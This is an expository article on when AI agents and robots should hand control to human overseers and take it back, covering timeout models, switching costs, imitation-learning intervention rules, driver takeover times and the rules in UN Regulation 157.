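An answer is memoryless if the chance of getting it in the next minute is the same however long the agent has waited. If answers are memoryless and the losses from waiting do not accelerate, the agent faces the same choice after an hour of silence as it did at the start. If asking was right at first, waiting is still right, and the agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. This holds even if the total loss could become large, because taking control back would not recover what has already been lost. The agent has a reason to take control back only if something changes, such as losses accelerating or silence making an answer less likely.

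According to the second lemma, postponing is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected wait cost by more than the cost of the postponement. In the version of the model where wait costs rise exponentially, postponing helps most when a prompt answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely, because extra time is unnecessary if the user is about to answer and useless if the user never will. Postponing has no benefit if the wait cost rises by the same amount every minute before and after the postponement.

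According to the third lemma, every number of postponements is optimal for some combination of harm from waiting, response times and decision quality. Together, the lemmas rule out a universal strategy, since a one-way transfer of the decision is best in some settings and repeated trading is best in others.

### Setting a timeout

Suppose the wait cost is 1 per minute, and the human's decision is worth 20 more than the agent's. Compared with acting at once, asking and waiting until T gains

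G(T) = 20 [1 − S(T)] − ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt.

The first part is 20 times the chance of an answer by T. The second is the average time spent waiting, which equals the average wait cost here. Let h(T) = f(T)/S(T) be the chance per minute of an answer, given that none has come yet. Differentiating gives

G′(T) = S(T) [20 h(T) − 1],

so the agent should keep waiting as long as h(T) is above 1/20 per minute.

If answer times are memoryless with a mean of 5 minutes, h is always 1/5, which is above 1/20. The agent should then ask and wait as long as it takes, for an expected gain of 20 − 5 = 15. With a mean of 60 minutes, h is always 1/60, which is below 1/20, so the agent should act at once. Waiting for the answer would lose 40 on average. Users of Electric Elves took about five minutes to answer a message at their workstation and about an hour on a handheld device, so both means are realistic for that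 system.

In neither case is there a reason to wait for a while and then give up. The reason appears when the agent doesn't know which kind of user it has. Let the user be the fast type with probability 0.7 and the slow type with probability 0.3. The chance of no answer by time t is then

S(t) = 0.7 e^(−t/5) + 0.3 e^(−t/60).

Silence is now evidence, because a fast user would probably have answered already. After five minutes without an answer, the probability that the user is the fast type has fallen from 70% to 48%. The agent should stop waiting when h(t) = 1/20, which means that 20 f(t) = S(t), or

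2.8 e^(−t/5) + 0.1 e^(−t/60) = 0.7 e^(−t/5) + 0.3 e^(−t/60).

Collecting terms gives 2.1 e^(−t/5) = 0.2 e^(−t/60), so e^(11t/60) = 10.5 and

t = (60/11) ln 10.5 ≈ 12.8 minutes.

By then, the probability that the user is the fast type has fallen to 18%. It keeps falling, so waiting never becomes worthwhile again.

| Timeout | Expected gain over acting at once |
|---|---|
| None: the agent acts at once | 0 |
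| 5 minutes | 5.7 |
| 12.8 minutes | 7.4 |
| 30 minutes | 5.8 |
| No limit | −1.5 |

The gain is fairly flat around the best timeout, so a moderate error in setting it does little harm. Misjudging the shape of the response-time distribution does more harm. The average response time in this mixture is 21.5 minutes. A designer who knew only this average and assumed that response times were memoryless would conclude that asking loses 1.5, have the agent act at once, and give up the entire gain of 7.4. Setting a timeout requires knowing the spread of response times as well as the average, and preferably having some indication of which type of user the agent is waiting for.

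### The Electric Elves in use

Electric Elves used the user's location as such a sign. In the final version, the agent planned with a Markov decision process, which works out the best action for every possible state by looking ahead at what may follow. The states included the user's location, the time until the meeting and how often the agent had already postponed it. If the user left the office, the agent could change its strategy.

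The table shows expected utilities that Scerri and colleagues calculated from the simpler model for three situations.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait without limit | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user active in it and now in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user active in it but away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
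| Large meeting, user passive in it and away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from the assumption that the wait cost grows exponentially, which overstates the importance of any meeting, so the other columns are more informative. Asking first is worth a lot when the user is in the office. In the last row it is worth no more than acting at once, presumably because the best timeout is close to zero.

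Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these delays on their own. None of the four earlier failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users started coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

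This result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in the developers' own research group. The new agents also gave wrongful cancellations a large penalty and could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Either change might have prevented some of the failures even without better timing.

The agents also decided when to close the bidding for a presentation slot, but they didn't need the planner for this because the conditions hardly changed from week to week. The developers replaced the planner with three lines of code for "ask, then act". In tests on recorded auctions, the simple version closed the bidding within a few hours of when the planner had.

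Scerri and colleagues also generated random settings with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, including an agent that could answer instantly but made the worst decisions. The best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When it rose fast, the best strategy was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then take control back. Longer sequences of transfers were useful mainly when the harm rose at a rate between these extremes. These results depend on how the researchers drew the random settings and on their assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so 70% is not an estimate for real workplaces.

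As making teammates wait became more harmful, the number of situations in which the agent asked for help rose and then fell. When waiting did little harm, the agent's mistakes did little harm too, so it acted alone. When waiting did great harm, the agent couldn't wait for an answer and again acted alone, although its decisions were now poor. A low number of requests alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is safe on its own or under so much time pressure that asking no longer helps.

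### What to do when time runs out

The agent in the timeout example can act when time runs out because its decision is worth only 20 less than the human's. Suppose instead that the agent, like the one migrating the database, has to delete one of two versions of the records. Safely abandoning the job is worth 0, the engineer's decision is worth 20, and the agent's guess is worth −180 because it may destroy the only good copy. The response times and the penalty for waiting stay the same.

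If the agent can only wait or guess, the human's decision is now worth 200 more than the agent's. The agent should wait as long as h is above 1/200, and even the slow type answers faster than that. So it should never take the decision back, although waiting without limit has an expected value of −1.5.

The agent has a better option if it can stop safely. The engineer's decision is again worth 20 more than the best default, so the best timeout is still 12.8 minutes. By then 30% of requests are still unanswered, and the strategy is worth 7.4 if the agent abandons the job at that point but about −46 if it guesses. The timeout and the default have to be chosen together, and a bad default can do far more harm than a badly timed one. CHAP, a protocol that lets an agent attach a deadline and a default answer to a question, leaves both choices to its users.

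The agent may also be able to pause without giving up the job. Suppose that putting the database into a safe read-only state reduces the payoff by 5 once, but lowers the loss from waiting to 0.1 per minute. Pausing at once and waiting for the engineer is then worth 20 − 5 − 0.1 × 21.5 = 12.85, which is more than any timeout in the example. Even the slow type is now worth waiting for. When an overseer is slow but reliable, being able to wait safely and with little loss can be worth more than choosing a good time to take control back.

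But a safe pause isn't always available. A car on a motorway can't stop in its lane while the driver decides what to do, so it needs a time budget and often a fallback controller that can bring it to a safe place. The office agents had no neutral option either, because if they stayed silent, people were left sitting in a meeting room. Postponing was the nearest thing to a pause, but the disruption from a harmless-looking default can add up if the agent keeps using it, as happened with the meeting that was moved almost 50 times.

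The model allows for human mistakes in principle, but the version built into Electric Elves assumed that every answer from a user was correct. The model also treats each decision separately, but Scerri and colleagues point out that a user who receives many questions at once will answer each one more slowly. A timeout based on single questions will then be wrong when the agent needs help most often. The agent also cannot always tell whether the user has seen the question.

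Some users of Electric Elves did not want the agent to make this trade-off for them. The system let them forbid particular actions, and some used this to stop the agent from acting alone in situations such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer. Under such a rule, the agent cannot take control back in those cases. This is safe if the user answers, but otherwise the agent waits indefinitely, as it did in the first version.

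Scerri and colleagues suggest another option for future work, in which the agent makes the decision if time runs out but the user can reverse it later. In the database job, the agent could save both versions of the records before deleting one from the new system. The engineer's answer would still be useful an hour later, though any steps that relied on the wrong version would have to be redone.

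## The cost of switching back and forth

An overseer who steps in and out does less of the task than one who takes over for good, but each change of control adds work. In the database job, the engineer has to leave other work and read the log, and the agent later has to catch up on the engineer's changes. If switching adds enough work, a one-way handoff takes less effort overall.

Suppose a job has 100 steps and five risky stretches of two steps each, the first of which starts at step 21. An engineer who takes over for good at step 21 does 80 steps after a single switch. An engineer who steps in for each risky stretch does only 10 steps but needs ten switches, five in each direction. Let s be the cost of one switch, measured in steps of the engineer's work. The two arrangements cost the same when

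80 + s = 10 + 10s,

which gives s = 70/9, or about 7.8 steps. Below that, stepping in and out is cheaper, and above it the one-way handoff is.

As a compromise, the engineer can stay in control between risky stretches that lie close together. This adds one step of work for every safe step in the gap but avoids two switches, so it reduces the total work if the gap is shorter than 2s steps. The table assumes that the risky stretches are at steps 21–22, 26–27, 31–32, 61–62 and 81–82.

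| What the engineer does | Steps | Switches | Total if s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in for each risky stretch | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 110 | 210 |
| Also works through the two 3-step gaps | 16 | 6 | 22 | 46 | 76 | 136 |
| Also works through the 18-step gap | 34 | 4 | 38 | 54 | 74 | 114 |
| Keeps control from step 21 to step 82 | 62 | 2 | 64 | 72 | 82 | 102 |
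| Takes over for good at step 21 | 80 | 1 | 81 | 85 | 90 | 100 |

If each switch adds 10 steps, a one-way handoff is better than stepping in five times, but stepping in twice for longer is better than either. In this layout, the one-way handoff is the best option only if each switch adds more than 18 steps.

The calculation assumes that the engineer knows in advance where the risky steps are. In practice the system has to predict them, and one missed stretch may do more harm than several unnecessary switches. Each new call for help can also add a delay, which the table leaves out.

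### Putting a price on control and on switches

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, developed an algorithm that learns when to switch between a human and a machine. They model the problem as a Markov decision process with two layers. In the first layer, a switching policy looks at the current state and at who acted last, and picks who acts next. In the second, that party chooses an action in its usual way, and the environment moves to a new state. Each step costs

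c_e(state, action) + c_c(who acts) + c_x(who acts, who acted before).

The first term is the harm done in the environment, such as hitting an obstacle. The second is a penalty for having that party in control, which is normally higher for a human. The third is a penalty for switching, which is zero if the same party stays in control. The designer sets these penalties. The algorithm learns how each party tends to act in each state and how the environment responds to each action.

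Because switching has a cost, the best choice of who acts depends on who is already in control. Let D be the expected saving, now and later, from having the human act instead of the machine, excluding any switching cost at this step. If a switch costs c in either direction, the machine should hand control to the human when D is above c, and the human should hand it back when D is below −c. Between these values, whoever has control should keep it. Without a switching cost, a single threshold at zero would be enough. D is a version of the intervention advantage.

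The algorithm starts with no data on either party. Before each episode, it computes the best switching policy under the most favourable assumptions its data still allow, so it tries options it knows little about. It then runs that policy and updates its estimates. Regret is the algorithm's total extra cost compared with the best possible switching policy. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero.

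For one human and one machine, this guarantee is no better than that of UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm, and it is weaker if there are more possible actions than parties. The algorithm helps when many teams work in similar surroundings, such as a car maker's customers driving on the same roads. It can then pool what it learns about the roads while learning each driver's habits separately.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated three-lane road, in episodes of ten steps. The penalty was 2 for driving onto grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on empty roads, while the simulated human steered towards whichever square looked safest according to a noisy estimate, so the human did better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse in light traffic. Over 20,000 episodes, the algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and switch to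 the human as traffic grew. It did about as well as UCRL2 with one team, and much better with ten teams that shared what they learned about the road.

This test set a penalty of 0.2 for each step of human control and 0.1 for each switch, so a switch counted as much as half a step of the human's work. The break-even value in the database example is about 16 times as high. The experiment therefore covers only the easy case, in which the penalty for switching is low and frequent switching makes sense. The model also assumes that the human takes control instantly. The proof allows the human to drive worse after a switch, but only for the first step.

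A system can also reduce switching by considering it less often. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), a managing program chooses a driver, human or automatic, who keeps control until the car breaks a constraint, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. The manager then chooses again, and its training penalises it for having to do so. In some simulated driving scenarios, the team's performance reached about 187% of the better driver's performance alone. Because the manager reacts only after a violation, the constraints need enough margin for the new driver to recover.

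### When the human may not step in

In the model of Balazadeh and colleagues, the human takes control whenever the switching policy calls for it. Real overseers can fail to do so because they are distracted or trust the machine too much. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model called Flip-Team.

The model tracks the physical state, such as a drone's height and speed, and a switching state that records who is in control. If the human has control, it passes to the agent only when both agree. If the agent has control, the human can get it in two ways. In a coordinated handoff, the agent asks, the human accepts, and control always passes. In an override, the agent has not asked, and control passes only with probability p. This probability represents everything that affects whether the human steps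 in unprompted, including attention, trust and workload.

Let H be the human's cost of a takeover attempt, A the agent's cost of asking, and D again the expected saving from human control. An attempted override saves D with probability p and costs H either way. It is better than letting the agent continue if pD is greater than H, which means

D > H/p.

With H = 2, the saving has to exceed 2.5 if p is 0.8, and 10 if p is 0.2. This result assumes that the human makes the effort even when no override follows, as when an operator studies the screen and then leaves the agent alone. If only completed overrides took effort, p would cancel out and the threshold would be H, however inattentive the human was.

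A coordinated handoff costs H + A but is certain to work. If A = 1, it is worthwhile whenever D is above 3. At p = 0.8, an override is the best choice for savings between 2.5 and 5, and above 5 a handoff is better because its certainty outweighs the extra cost of asking. At p = 0.2, an override is never best, because it is worthwhile only when D is above 10, and by then a handoff is already better. In general, an override can be the best choice only if p is at least H/(H + A), which is two thirds here. An agent with an inattentive overseer should therefore ask for help instead of relying on the overseer to notice a problem.

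(The theorem as printed starts coordinated handoffs at D = A/(1 − p) when p is low. With these numbers that is 1.25, which cannot justify a handoff that costs 3. The paper's own table of costs gives H + A as the threshold for a handoff in that case.)

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height. The "human" was a controller that corrected errors quickly but at a high cost, and the agent was a slower one with a lower cost. They set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end, and gave these values to the algorithm. Over 1,000 runs, Flip-Team's average cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than the human controller's alone (43.2) and 11% lower than the agent's alone (45.6). The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which its results table does not support.

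A simple rule that used the human controller whenever the drone was too far from its target did worst, with a cost of 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the rule averaged 0.92 switches per run, compared with 1.8 for Flip-Team. Poor timing is a more likely explanation than too many switches.

No people took part, and each run simulated only three seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to take over a drone and give it back. It is also unclear how to measure p in practice. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest dividing the number of overrides by the number of occasions on which the agent was in control and had not asked for help, but this would make the operator of an agent that rarely needs correcting look inattentive.

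### Separate thresholds for calling and giving back

Many systems have no reliable estimate of D and instead use a warning score to decide when to switch control. If the same threshold applies in both directions, control passes back and forth every few steps when the score hovers around it. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a separate threshold for each direction. A thermostat may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 so it doesn't click on and off all day. Similarly, a robot can call its overseer when the score is high and take control back only once the score is well below that level.

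Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) applied this in *LazyDAgger* to robots that learn by imitating a human supervisor, who takes over at difficult moments. As in the database example, they measured the supervisor's burden as the number of switches times the time each switch takes, plus the number of actions the supervisor takes.

LazyDAgger builds on an earlier method, SafeDAgger, which predicts how far the robot's next action would be from the supervisor's. SafeDAgger calls the supervisor when the predicted difference is above a threshold and returns control to the robot as soon as the prediction falls below it. LazyDAgger calls the supervisor in the same way but uses a different test to return control. While the supervisor is in control, it measures the difference between the supervisor's actual action and the one the robot would have taken, and it returns control only when that difference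 is below a second, lower threshold.

LazyDAgger cut the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46% in three simulated walking tasks with a trained program as supervisor. The supervisor's turns were longer, so whether the total burden fell depended on how long a switch took. It fell regardless of switch length in the first task, but only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in the second and 7.6 in the third.

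The clearest evidence comes from a test of SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger on a real two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth with a person's help. Both methods used the same fixed robot program and the same rule for calling the person, and differed only in when they gave control back. Over ten trials each, SafeDAgger made 53 switches and used 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger made 21 switches and used 43 human actions. LazyDAgger's burden was lower if a switch took longer than about 0.28 of an action. It also completed the task eight times, against two for SafeDAgger, which often returned control before the person had got the cloth past the difficult part. In LazyDAgger's two failures, the robot did not call the person when it should have, which a better rule for returning control cannot fix.

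Ten trials of one task is a small sample, and fewer switches do not always help. In a later test, a simulated robot had to put a ring over a peg. With human help, LazyDAgger succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and SafeDAgger in 17, although SafeDAgger called for help more than twice as often.

That test comes from *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the warning score. A large difference between the robot's action and the human's is harmless while the arm moves through empty space, but a small one matters when the gripper closes on the ring. ThriftyDAgger therefore calls the human if the situation is unlike those in its training data, or if it estimates a high risk of failing the task. It returns control to the robot only when the robot's action is close to the human's and the risk is below a second, lower threshold.

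The user sets a budget for calls, such as 1% of time steps, from which the system derives its thresholds. With a 1% budget, it calls when the risk is higher than in 99% of the states the robot has visited, and gives control back only when the risk is below the median. Because these thresholds are far apart, the human's turns are long. During training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger made 0.88 calls and used 43.6 human actions per successful episode, compared with 1.46 calls and 13.2 actions for LazyDAgger. On these averages, ThriftyDAgger puts less burden on the human only if switching in and back out takes longer than about 52 actions. In return, the robot learned more, and after training it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger.

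Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots on this task. With the methods in which a robot calls for help, they played a memory card game between calls. With HG-DAgger, the fourth method, they watched all three robots and decided when to step in.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game |
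| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

LazyDAgger involved less than half as many interventions as SafeDAgger and about as many human actions, and the robots placed more rings. ThriftyDAgger involved only about two fewer interventions than LazyDAgger, but the robots placed nearly twice as many rings, so most of that gain probably came from calling the human at better moments. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with the other two methods.

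### Newer rules for robots that learn

A fixed threshold can keep a robot asking for help with things it has already learned. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a model to predict whether an expert would step in, and its score falls as the robot's actions approach the expert's. The robot gives up control when the score is in the top 5% of recent values, and resumes when its action is about as close to the expert's as usual. After 2,000 steps of expert help in a driving simulator, their agent succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert itself. The experts were neural networks, so these results don't measure how interruptions affect people, and the main comparison limited the number of expert steps rather than switches.

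Hysteresis also fails if the overseer and the robot handle a recovery differently, because their actions may never become similar enough for control to return. *AutoIntervene* (2026) found that LazyDAgger kept the operator in control too long for this reason. RND-DAgger, which uses one novelty threshold for both directions, had the opposite problem and could take control from the robot right after returning it. A longer wait before returning control only delayed the problem. *AutoIntervene* calls the operator mainly when the camera view no longer resembles successful runs. Before returning control, it also checks that the robot's proposed action resembles what worked in those runs.

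When the overseer is a model, the system can directly limit how long it stays in control. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model can take over a robot for a limited number of steps, based on how long the skill normally takes. Before returning control, the model positions the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, and repeats the instruction for the current part of the task. It then lets the robot act for a short time and checks for progress. In one episode, the robot kept delivering a knife instead of a peeler. The model guided the gripper to the peeler and returned control, and the robot finished the task.

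With a physical robot, the switch itself can do damage. The robot's fingers may jump if the operator's hand is in a different position from the robot's at takeover. According to *ROVE* (2026), earlier work found that such a mismatch can also make the robot perform worse after the intervention. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a display that helps the operator match the robot's pose before taking over. The system then blends from the robot's last hand command to the operator's over two seconds. This makes the switch smoother but delays full control, which is a problem if the robot is about to drop something.

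Switching costs matter less as the robot improves. In *Recova* (2026), a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile over four rounds of training with human corrections. A person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The same would happen in the database job if the agent learned to handle all but the first risky stretch. Stepping in would then take 2 + 2s steps of work, and taking over for good would still take 80 + s, so the one-way handoff would take less work only if a switch took more than 78 steps.

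## Human drivers taking over from automation

A car on a motorway keeps moving while a person takes control, whereas a robot smoothing a cloth can hold still. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 28 metres closer to whatever it could not handle for every second the driver needs to take over. Driving is therefore a hard test for any arrangement that gives a person control at short notice, and researchers have measured many such handovers.

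The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a person can), and three of them are relevant here.

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and correct the car when necessary. The United Nations has a separate regulation for these systems, No. 171.
- Level 3, or "eyes-off" driving: the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car requests it.
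- Level 4: within the conditions it was built for, the car needs nobody on standby. If it cannot continue, it brings itself to a safe stop.

Most takeover research concerns Level 3, because only that level depends on a person who is not watching to start driving within seconds.

### From the request to the first input

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 100 km/h while its driver watches a film. A crash that the system cannot handle blocks the lane ahead, so the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. The time budget runs from this signal to the moment the automation stops or reaches its limit, which in this case is when the car would reach the crash. The driver has to look up, find the wheel, work out what is wrong and decide whether to brake or change lanes. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

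*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this sequence. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if it turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some studies stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands reach the wheel. The review leaves these out because reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in every situation.

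Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered 520 takeover cases from earlier studies. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Since these are means, individual drivers must have varied even more.

Road tests produced much shorter takeover times. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The mean was 0.83 seconds at the fastest manufacturer and 3.10 at the slowest, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14. This is weak evidence that ordinary drivers take over faster on real roads than in simulators. Test drivers are normally employees whose job is to watch the car, so the road figures mostly describe overseers who were already paying attention. People in simulators are often reading or talking on the phone when asked to take over.

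Drivers take longer to take over in dense traffic. In a 2016 study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. Age had no significant effect in that study, but in a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. The standard deviations in the two studies were between about 1 and 1.8 seconds, so the differences between drivers in the same situation were often larger than the differences in average time between situations.

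Takeover time also depends on the time budget. Wu and colleagues (2024) found an average takeover time of 2.07 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond and 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. Drivers respond faster when they have less time, but they tend to overreact and drive poorly. A short average takeover time may only reflect the short time budget set by the experimenters.

### Why an average is a poor basis for a time budget

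Takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, and a small group takes much longer. A budget based on the average fails this group, and it also fails many ordinary drivers, because they still have to brake or change lanes after the first input. Liang and colleagues call the time left for this the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit they had set.

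If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, with a median of 2.3 seconds and a mean of 2.72 seconds, their standard deviation is 1.7 seconds. That is close to the spread Li and colleagues found among drivers who had been reading.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet steered or braked when it ends | Drivers with a buffer of less than four seconds |
|---|---|---|
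| 2.72 s (the mean) | 39% | 100% |
| 7 s | 2.7% | 32% |
| 10 s | 0.6% | 5% |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 0.3% |

With a time budget equal to the mean of 2.72 seconds, 39% of drivers would do nothing before the car crashed, and the rest would have at most 2.72 seconds to avoid the crash. With a budget of seven seconds, more than twice the mean, a third of drivers would still have too little time to finish the manoeuvre safely. The example ignores that drivers hurry when time is short, so the top row is too pessimistic about how soon they would first act.

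Even small percentages matter across a fleet. If drivers received a million takeover requests with a time budget of ten seconds, roughly 6,000 would end without a response. A longer budget helps only if the car can detect early enough that it will need the driver. A car whose sensors reach 200 metres ahead has about seven seconds at 100 km/h and five and a half at 130 km/h, regardless of how long the driver needs.

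### Longer budgets and their limits

Experiments most often use a time budget of seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. The studies in the review recommend 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that also reported takeover times, the recommended budget averages 8.65 seconds, made up of 2.65 seconds of takeover time and a 6.00-second buffer. More than two thirds of the time drivers need therefore comes after the driver's first input, which is the moment most studies measure.

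Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome of a takeover, meaning its comfort and efficiency as well as its safety, follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the takeover time, the outcome is poor and may be a crash. As the budget grows past the takeover time, the outcome improves because drivers can look around and act calmly. Beyond some point, extra time makes the outcome slightly worse.

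The evidence for the rising half of the curve is good. The falling half is less certain, since it mainly reflects lost comfort and efficiency rather than more crashes. Very early requests may also be unsafe, because drivers may mistake them for false alarms and ignore them. In one study, drivers given nine seconds to take over paid more attention to their other task than drivers given seven. But older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The curve is a sketch based on such findings, and Liang and colleagues describe the experiments needed to measure it.

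Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested a fixed time budget on 57 people in a driving simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the participant did a memory task on a screen. Seven seconds before a crash site, the car beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The participant had to pass the crash in the left lane, return to the right lane and then give control back to the car. Each person did this nine times, with three traffic densities and three levels of difficulty in the memory task.

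In denser traffic, participants braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt they had too little time. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision and increased their sense of risk, but did not significantly change whether they felt they had enough time. So a driver's opinion is an unreliable guide to how long the time budget should be. A buffer of about five to six seconds gave the best results for both safety and comfort. The buffer participants preferred hardly changed with traffic or task.

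Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a roughly constant buffer. Cameras and steering sensors could show whether the driver is looking at the road or holding the wheel. The prediction has to be accurate for slow drivers in particular, because they need more time than the average.

### First response and recovered control

Manual driving starts with the driver's first input, but the driver may not yet have the car under control. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) recorded the steering, lane position and gaze of people resuming manual driving in a simulator. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, which is 13 to 15 times the average takeover time and long enough to travel about a kilometre at 100 km/h.

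The study compared two ways of ending the automation. In one, it switched off at regular intervals, so drivers could expect it. In the other, it switched off after they had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers looked at the road ahead more steadily when the transfers were predictable, and after the first ten seconds or so they also steered more steadily. When the transfers were triggered by looking away, drivers' gaze kept wandering for some time after they had taken over.

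Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regain control better when they expect the transfer. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate surprise from distraction, because the unexpected transfers happened when drivers were looking away from the road. The finding that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car is less open to this objection, since it held in both conditions.

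If this result also holds on real roads, it affects how often control should change hands. In the database example, each switch took a fixed amount of the engineer's effort, which could be weighed against the steps saved. When a driver takes over, much of the harm comes from poor driving just after the switch, and someone who hands back control after half a minute may never reach stable control. Short turns worked well for two language models writing a summary together, but they suit drivers poorly. A driver who has to take over at roadworks is probably safer keeping control for several kilometres than returning it at the first clear stretch and being asked to take over again soon afterwards.

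### The hardest moments with the least practice

Taking over is difficult partly because the driver has lost situation awareness. The psychologist Mica Endsley, who developed the concept, divides it into noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Someone who has been driving for ten minutes knows that a motorcycle is just behind the left rear window, while someone who has been watching a film sees the crash ahead on looking up but has to check the mirrors to find the motorcycle. Regaining this awareness takes longer when there are more vehicles to find, which is one likely reason takeovers are slower and rougher in dense traffic. The loss of awareness also explains how a driver can react quickly but wrongly, such as by swerving into an occupied lane.

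Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can, often because they regard people as unreliable. This leaves the operator to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use, and a feel for the current state of the process, which takes so long to build that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. When the automation fails, something unusual is often happening, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation. The most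 reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument about fading skills is still fairly weak for eyes-off cars, because the few on sale so far have driven themselves only on certain motorways and their owners still do most of the driving. The argument will become stronger as automation covers more of each trip, especially since car owners, unlike airline pilots, generally don't practise handling failures in simulators. The argument about awareness applies from the first trip, because a driver who watches a film for a few minutes can lose track of the traffic.

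One response is to train drivers better. Another is to have the automation handle the most dangerous seconds and transfer control only when the driver is ready. International rules for eyes-off cars mostly take the second approach.

### When the driver does not answer

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's attention. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally limited them to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h.

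When the system reaches a limit, it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, events follow this order.

| Time since the request | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, stop films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensify the warning and add a physical one, such as vibration, if the car is moving |
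| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, with the hazard lights on and fairly gentle braking to a stop |
| After stopping | Remain stationary until someone gives it a manual input |

During the ten seconds the car may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops.

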